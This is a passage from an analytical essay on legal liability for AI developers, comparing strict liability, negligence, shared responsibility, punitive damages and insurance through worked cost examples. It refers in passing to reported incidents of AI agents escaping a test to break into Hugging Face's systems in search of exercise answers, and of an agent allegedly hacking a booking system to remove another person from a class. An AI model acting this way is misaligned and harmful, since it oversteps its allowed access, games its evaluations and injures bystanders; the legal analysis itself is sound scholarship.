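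American law would have to change for strict liability to cover most breaches. Courts generally reserve it for uncommon activities that are very dangerous even when people take care. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, finds that no other country requires the activity to be uncommon, and considers the requirement a mistake because it protects dangerous activities simply for being widespread. American courts have classed running a dam, spraying pesticides and setting off fireworks as common. They might class chatbots the same way, though only a few companies test hacking agents with the safeguards switched off. Porcaro concedes that courts have also traditionally applied the doctrine to injuries and property damage, not to stolen data or financial loss.

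English law has a rule that fits an escaped agent better. In *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), water from a reservoir burst through an old mine shaft and flooded a neighbour's coal mines. The House of Lords made the reservoir's owner pay even though he was not at fault, because he had brought onto his land something that would be dangerous if it escaped.

The main objection to strict liability is that it would cover far too much. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. Hardly anyone would want the developer to repay the stolen money just because its model taught programming well. Henderson, in *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026), adds that AI products differ too much for one rule, since a treadmill that uses AI is much less dangerous than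 a demolition robot.

Supporters can answer both points by narrowing the rule. The programming tutor did what its developer intended, so nobody breached it. If strict liability applied only when an agent left its test environment or a thief took the weights of a highly capable model, it would not cover the tutor or the treadmill. Jailbreaks would still be a hard case, because the person who defeats the safeguard is often a paying customer.

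### Paying for harm that reasonable care would have prevented

Negligence law already makes companies pay for carelessness, and its best-known test comes from a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944, the barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge. The barge's attendant had left 21 hours earlier. If anyone had been aboard to notice the leak, nearby tugs could have kept the barge afloat. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, reasoned that an owner is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the resulting loss (L), or B < PL. The court decided that the barge's owner should have kept someone aboard during daylight working hours.

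In the earlier budget example, a breach costs the developer $20 million and outsiders $160 million. The developer spends $1 million on extra security, although $5 million would be best for everyone, so the burden in the formula is the additional $4 million. Spending it would cut the chance of a breach from 10% to about 3.3%. Whether that is worth the money depends on whose losses the court counts.

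| Losses counted | Total loss in a breach | Expected saving from the extra $4 million | Careless not to spend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own | $20 million | $1.3 million | No |
| The developer's, plus $30 million of outsiders' losses | $50 million | $3.3 million | No |
| Everyone's | $180 million | $12 million | Yes |

The answer changes once the total reaches $60 million. The second row could describe a court that leaves out most purely financial losses. That court would find that the developer had taken reasonable care, even though the developer's decision left people worse off overall.

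Courts also need to apply the formula to each increase in spending separately. Raising the budget from $1 million to $10 million would cost $9 million and save everyone combined about $14.7 million, so a plaintiff could call the developer careless for not doing it. But the last $5 million would save only about $2.7 million, so the developer should have spent $5 million rather than $10 million.

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the best general rule because it is flexible. Negligence can cover a model that a company uses only internally, or weights the company guards badly, while product liability may not apply to something the company never sold.

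Critics reply that victims will struggle to prove carelessness when developers hold the evidence and have few settled practices. *The T.J. Hooper* partly answers this by showing that courts don't have to wait for the industry to agree. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that voluntary standards such as NIST's guidance on AI risk may already carry legal weight. Ramakrishnan would also let a jury infer carelessness from a model's behaviour alone when it does something close to a deliberate crime. Hugging Face could then get its case to a jury without expert evidence about OpenAI's test environment, though OpenAI could still try to show it had been careful.

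Ramakrishnan sees another gap in current law. If a badly made AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the developer may owe nothing, because negligence law seldom protects people against purely financial loss. He would extend the developer's duty to cases where a model does something that would be a serious wrong if a person did it. That would help some people harmed by AI agents, but probably not a Mercor contractor who lost income because a client paused its projects.

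A developer's duty also depends on what it could have foreseen. eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) says the developers had not anticipated the escape of OpenAI's models. But Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, warns that any accident looks almost impossible when described in enough detail. Few people would have predicted that agents would attack Hugging Face to look for answers to a set of exercises, but the general risk that an agent might leave a test and enter a stranger's computers was much easier to foresee.

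### How the two rules affect care, activity and proof

Shavell shows that, in a simple model, strict liability and negligence lead developers to take the same level of care. In the budget example, suppose a court applying negligence sets the standard at $5 million. A developer that spends only $1 million would then have to compensate outsiders for their losses, and its total expected cost would be $19 million a year, far more than the cost of meeting the standard.

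| Developer's expected yearly cost | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Extra security | $5.0 million | $5.0 million |
| Its own losses from breaches | $0.7 million | $0.7 million |
| Payments to outsiders | None | $5.3 million |
| Total | $5.7 million | $11.0 million |

The rules differ more in how much risky activity they allow. Suppose the AI system earns the developer $8 million a year before these costs. Under negligence, the developer makes $2.3 million after them and keeps the system running. Under strict liability, it loses $3 million, so it shuts the system down. If nobody else benefits from the system, shutting it down is the right decision, because the system produces $8 million of value at a total cost to everyone of $11 million.

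Negligence and strict liability lead to the same level of care only if courts can observe and judge every precaution. Shavell (2018) gives the example of a construction firm with an old crane. Under negligence, the firm may keep using the crane because a victim would find it hard to prove that the firm needed a new one. Strict liability gives the firm a reason to replace it, since the firm pays for every accident. Courts might find it similarly hard to judge how closely an AI developer's staff read security alerts. Negligence can also lead a company to overspend on precautions if it can't predict what a court will require.

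Strict liability could make potential victims less careful, since they would expect full compensation. Courts usually deal with this by reducing or refusing payment to victims who were careless themselves. The Hugging Face users whose working credentials were in a public dataset might then recover less than the company whose computers the agents broke into.

Strict liability lets victims claim compensation without proving carelessness. *Acting with AI* (2026) therefore argues that it compensates victims better when there is no evidence of how people and the AI system interacted. Strict liability does not necessarily make the legal system cheaper, because people would bring more claims even if each one cost less to decide.

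Victims may still have to prove something like fault even if an AI system counts as a product. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that American product liability has drifted back towards negligence for design flaws, where the victim has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed.

### Giving the duty to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

In Australia, a man asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class, according to Axios. The agent's developer, the man and the company that ran the booking system might each have been able to prevent this, and negligence law could hold more than one of them responsible.

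The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 for looking at which party could avoid an accident at the lowest cost. Suppose an AI supplier has 700 customers, and making their access tokens expire every hour would cost the supplier $300,000. Each customer could get similar protection by monitoring its own connection for $2,000, but that would total $1.4 million, so the supplier should change the tokens. Customers, however, should keep passwords out of their support requests, because they can do this much more easily than the supplier can find and remove them.

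Calabresi's idea works best when one party can prevent the accident alone. In the Drift theft, better protection of the tokens and fewer passwords in customers' records would each have reduced the damage. Shavell (2005) shows that when both parties' precautions matter, a court can hold each to its own standard of care and give both a reason to meet it.

Cloud computing offers a practical way to divide responsibility for security. The provider secures its buildings, hardware and basic software, while customers secure their own data and accounts. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, by an author at a security company, proposes similar divisions for AI. The developer of a chatbot would protect the service itself, and the customer would control who used it and what data they entered. A customer that built its own agents on the model would take on more of the work,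 including deciding how data moved between systems.

Such divisions of responsibility can leave gaps. According to a Security Boulevard article, when the company's researchers reported flaws in AI tools, the vendors almost always replied that the flaws were not their problem. Bystanders are in an even worse position because they never agreed to the division and may not know which company to blame.

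One reply is joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the whole loss from any responsible party and leaves those parties to divide the cost. Porcaro suggests it for the company that hosts a model and the user who runs it. If a court assigns 70% of a $1 million loss to a bankrupt deployer and 30% to the developer, and each owes only its own share, the victim gets $300,000. Under joint and several liability, the developer pays the full $1 million, which protects the victim but makes the developer pay for the deployer's mistake as well as its own.

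The right division of liability may also change as AI improves. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) models a person who can check an AI system's output before acting on it. Making that person liable is worthwhile only if it gets them to check. Once the system is accurate enough that checking adds little, making the developer liable is better because it gives the developer a reason to improve the system further. The model is about false answers rather than breaches, but the same reasoning could apply to a deployer that supervises an agent.

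A 2026 Colorado act splits fault between developers and deployers according to how much each was to blame, as *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) explains. The act covers discrimination by automated decision systems, not breaches. Juries may not assign shares of blame neutrally. The paper cites research by Best and Donohue, which found that juries were less likely to put a victim's share above 50% in states where such a victim gets nothing than in states where the victim still gets something. The juries may have adjusted the shares so that the victim would be paid.

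### Counting less than the full harm

Someone who steals a model and uses it to rob a company has chosen to commit a crime, and the developer is a victim too, so it can seem unfair to make the developer pay for the damage. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes a legal version of this argument, in which a developer says that a user who jailbroke its model broke the chain of causation. The paper would allow this defence only for sophisticated jailbreaks, since otherwise a developer could use its own weak safeguards as an excuse.

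The same answer applies to theft, because the security exists to stop thieves. The thief's guilt doesn't change how much harm a $4 million precaution would prevent. The argument for excusing developers is stronger when the thief is a government. Weil concedes that developers may be unable to keep out state hackers even if they are liable for the damage, and suggests combining security rules with direct government help.

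Developers may also deserve some allowance for benefits they can't charge for. In the example above, strict liability led the developer to shut down a system that earned it $8 million and cost everyone a total of $11 million. Suppose the system also brings $6 million of benefits to people who don't pay for it, perhaps because it finds flaws in free software that many companies use. It is then worth $14 million, more than it costs, so shutting it down is a mistake. Ramakrishnan favours negligence partly for this reason.

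Weil would rather subsidise the benefits than excuse the harm. With a $4 million grant, the developer could continue, pay for every breach and still make $1 million. Weil adds that developers can often make a system safer without making it much less useful, and in those cases liability mainly leads them to do so. But the government would have to know which systems deserve a grant. Without a grant, strict liability stops worthwhile systems when the outside benefit is more than $3 million, and negligence allows harmful ones when it is less. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* also warns against trusting developers who say they can predict AI's benefits but not its harms.

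Another reason to charge less is that a stolen model may add little danger when a nearly equal one is free to download. Suppose thieves use a stolen model to break into 200 companies, but could have broken into 170 of them with a free model. If each company loses $1 million, the theft caused $30 million of harm, not $200 million, so a $30 million charge counts all the harm it caused. Shavell (2005) explains that making companies pay for harm they didn't cause can lead them to spend too much on prevention. This argument doesn't apply to a company that loses customers' records, because thieves couldn't get the same records from a free model.

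Checking whether the harm would have happened anyway also becomes unreliable when several developers are careless. If thieves steal equally capable models from two companies, each company can say that the other's model would have done the same damage. Neither theft then seems to have caused any harm, although the thieves needed at least one of the models. A related problem arises if a criminal used one of four developers' stolen models and nobody can tell which. Each developer is only 25% likely to be responsible, so under the usual standard of proof none of them pays. Courts have sometimes solved this by charging each company in proportion to the probability that it was responsible, so each of the four would pay $10 million of a $40 million loss.

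Strict security requirements can also favour large companies. A $2 million programme would cost a firm with $2 billion in revenue 0.1% of that revenue, but it would cost a firm with $10 million 20%. If small firms leave the market, more customers will depend on the same few suppliers, and a single failure will affect more of them. Yet breaches at small firms can harm outsiders too, as the LiteLLM attack showed. It would be fairer to base the requirements on how much a system can reach, so that a small firm whose product reads only public web pages would need to spend little.

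Few developers would publish their models' weights if they had to pay for everything people later did with copies that can't be withdrawn. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a compromise for frontier developers generally. Private bodies, overseen by government, would certify developers that chose to take part, and certified developers would be protected from liability for their customers' misuse. This would reduce the fear of unlimited claims, but victims would depend on the certifiers being strict. The protection Ball describes covers misuse by customers, so it would not obviously excuse a developer whose own agents escaped from a test.

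Liability could also make developers refuse help to people defending their own systems. If a developer must pay for damage from attacks its model assists, but earns nothing when the model helps prevent an attack, it has a reason to block both uses. Hugging Face's investigators ran into this kind of caution. Developers would be more willing to offer vetted access if the law protected them when a properly vetted customer turned out to be dishonest.

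### When the harm is larger than the company

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can lose. In the budget example, a breach costs $180 million in total, and the table shows how much developers with less than that to lose would spend on extra security.

| What the developer has to lose | Spending under strict liability | Spending under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $180 million or more | $5.0 million | $5.0 million |
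| $60 million | $2.5 million | $5.0 million |
| $50 million | $2.2 million | $2.2 million |
| $20 million | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |

Negligence works for somewhat poorer companies because a developer that meets the standard owes outsiders nothing. A developer with $60 million to lose would find it slightly cheaper to spend the full $5 million than to risk bankruptcy. Below about $56 million, taking the risk is cheaper, and the developer spends the same amount under both rules. If a breach could do trillions of dollars of damage, even the largest developers would be in this position.

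Weil's solution is to award punitive damages for catastrophes that could have happened but did not. For example, if an AI system running a drug trial deceived 100 people into taking part, and each suffered $100,000 of harm, ordinary compensation would total $10 million. If the jury also found that using such a deceptive system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm from that risk would be $2 billion. Weil would add that amount in punitive damages, or $20 million for each victim.

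Those damages are 200 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that few awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional. Courts also usually require malice or recklessness. The sum depends heavily on the estimated risk, which nobody knows well. A jury that put the risk at 0.02% would award a tenth as much. Weil replies that regulators have to make similar estimates, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes putting part of the money into an AI safety fund.

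Making companies pay for near misses could also teach them to prevent the small incidents that lead to lawsuits without doing much about the catastrophic risk. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges this problem and proposes awarding the highest damages when preventing the small harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk.

Another reason for punitive damages is that some offenders are never caught (Shavell 2005). If victims trace only one agent intrusion in four to its developer, the developer should pay four times the harm for each one they trace. Otherwise it would expect to pay for only a quarter of the harm.

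Compulsory insurance would make a developer pay for risk before anything went wrong. Weil would require more insurance for models with more dangerous abilities, and a developer could not release a model unless it found an affordable policy or raised enough money to insure itself. But if premiums only roughly reflect risk, insurance can weaken the incentive to take care, and Shavell argues that banning liability insurance could then work better.

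Henson (2024), in *I am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, would combine strict liability with insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act. That 1957 American law requires nuclear power companies to carry insurance up to a limit and caps their liability there. Weil opposes a cap for AI because engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to do this for AI systems of any ability. He wants developers to keep bearing the risk of the worst outcomes. A cap makes more sense if the aim is to ensure that victims get some money.

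A tax on expected harm would also be easier for a small company to pay than a claim after a disaster. In the budget example, a developer that spent $5 million on security would pay about $5.3 million a year in tax, instead of $160 million after a breach. But the tax would have to fall as security improved, and Weil doubts that governments could measure the risk well enough.

Governments can instead set security rules in advance. Ramakrishnan considers such rules urgently necessary because liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. A developer that finds a problem while testing its agents creates evidence that a future plaintiff could use. If tests were required, developers couldn't avoid creating that evidence by choosing not to test. Weil replies that regulators know less about the technology than developers do, and that their rules will sometimes be too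 strict or too lax. He still wants legislatures to announce strict liability in advance, because companies can't account for a penalty they don't yet expect.

### Disagreements about facts and about fairness

Better evidence could settle some of these disputes. Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree partly about whether courts can judge if AI development was careful. Researchers could test this by comparing verdicts with the conclusions of independent auditors who had seen the same evidence. They also disagree about how much useful work strict liability would stop. If one state adopted strict liability for escaped agents and a similar state didn't, researchers could compare which products developers withdrew and how many breaches followed in each. Incident records could show how much harm stolen models add, if investigators recorded which model the attackers used.

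Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. In the budget example, a developer that spends the right amount on security still leaves outsiders with $5.3 million of expected losses a year. If the developer would run the system under either rule, the choice of rule affects who pays for breaches but not how many occur.

One argument for making the developer pay is that the risk is one-sided. Hugging Face did not expose OpenAI to rogue agents of its own, whereas drivers endanger each other. The legal scholar George Fletcher thought that only one-sided risks justify strict liability, which makes people pay even when they are not at fault. Shavell (2018) rejects that limit because he is concerned with preventing accidents, and two-way risks cause accidents too. Ramakrishnan thinks both the law and ordinary moral opinion are deeply divided on when strict liability is fair.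 He mostly sets the question aside, partly because he thinks preventing harm may matter far more than fairness between the parties when the possible harm is enormous.

Fairness matters more in ordinary breaches, where a few people may bear the losses while many others enjoy the benefits. Suppose again that the AI system brings the public $6 million of benefits a year and costs outsiders $5.3 million. The net benefit is a good reason to let the developer run the system. But the public could compensate the victims in full and still be $700,000 better off, so the benefits don't justify leaving the victims to bear the losses.
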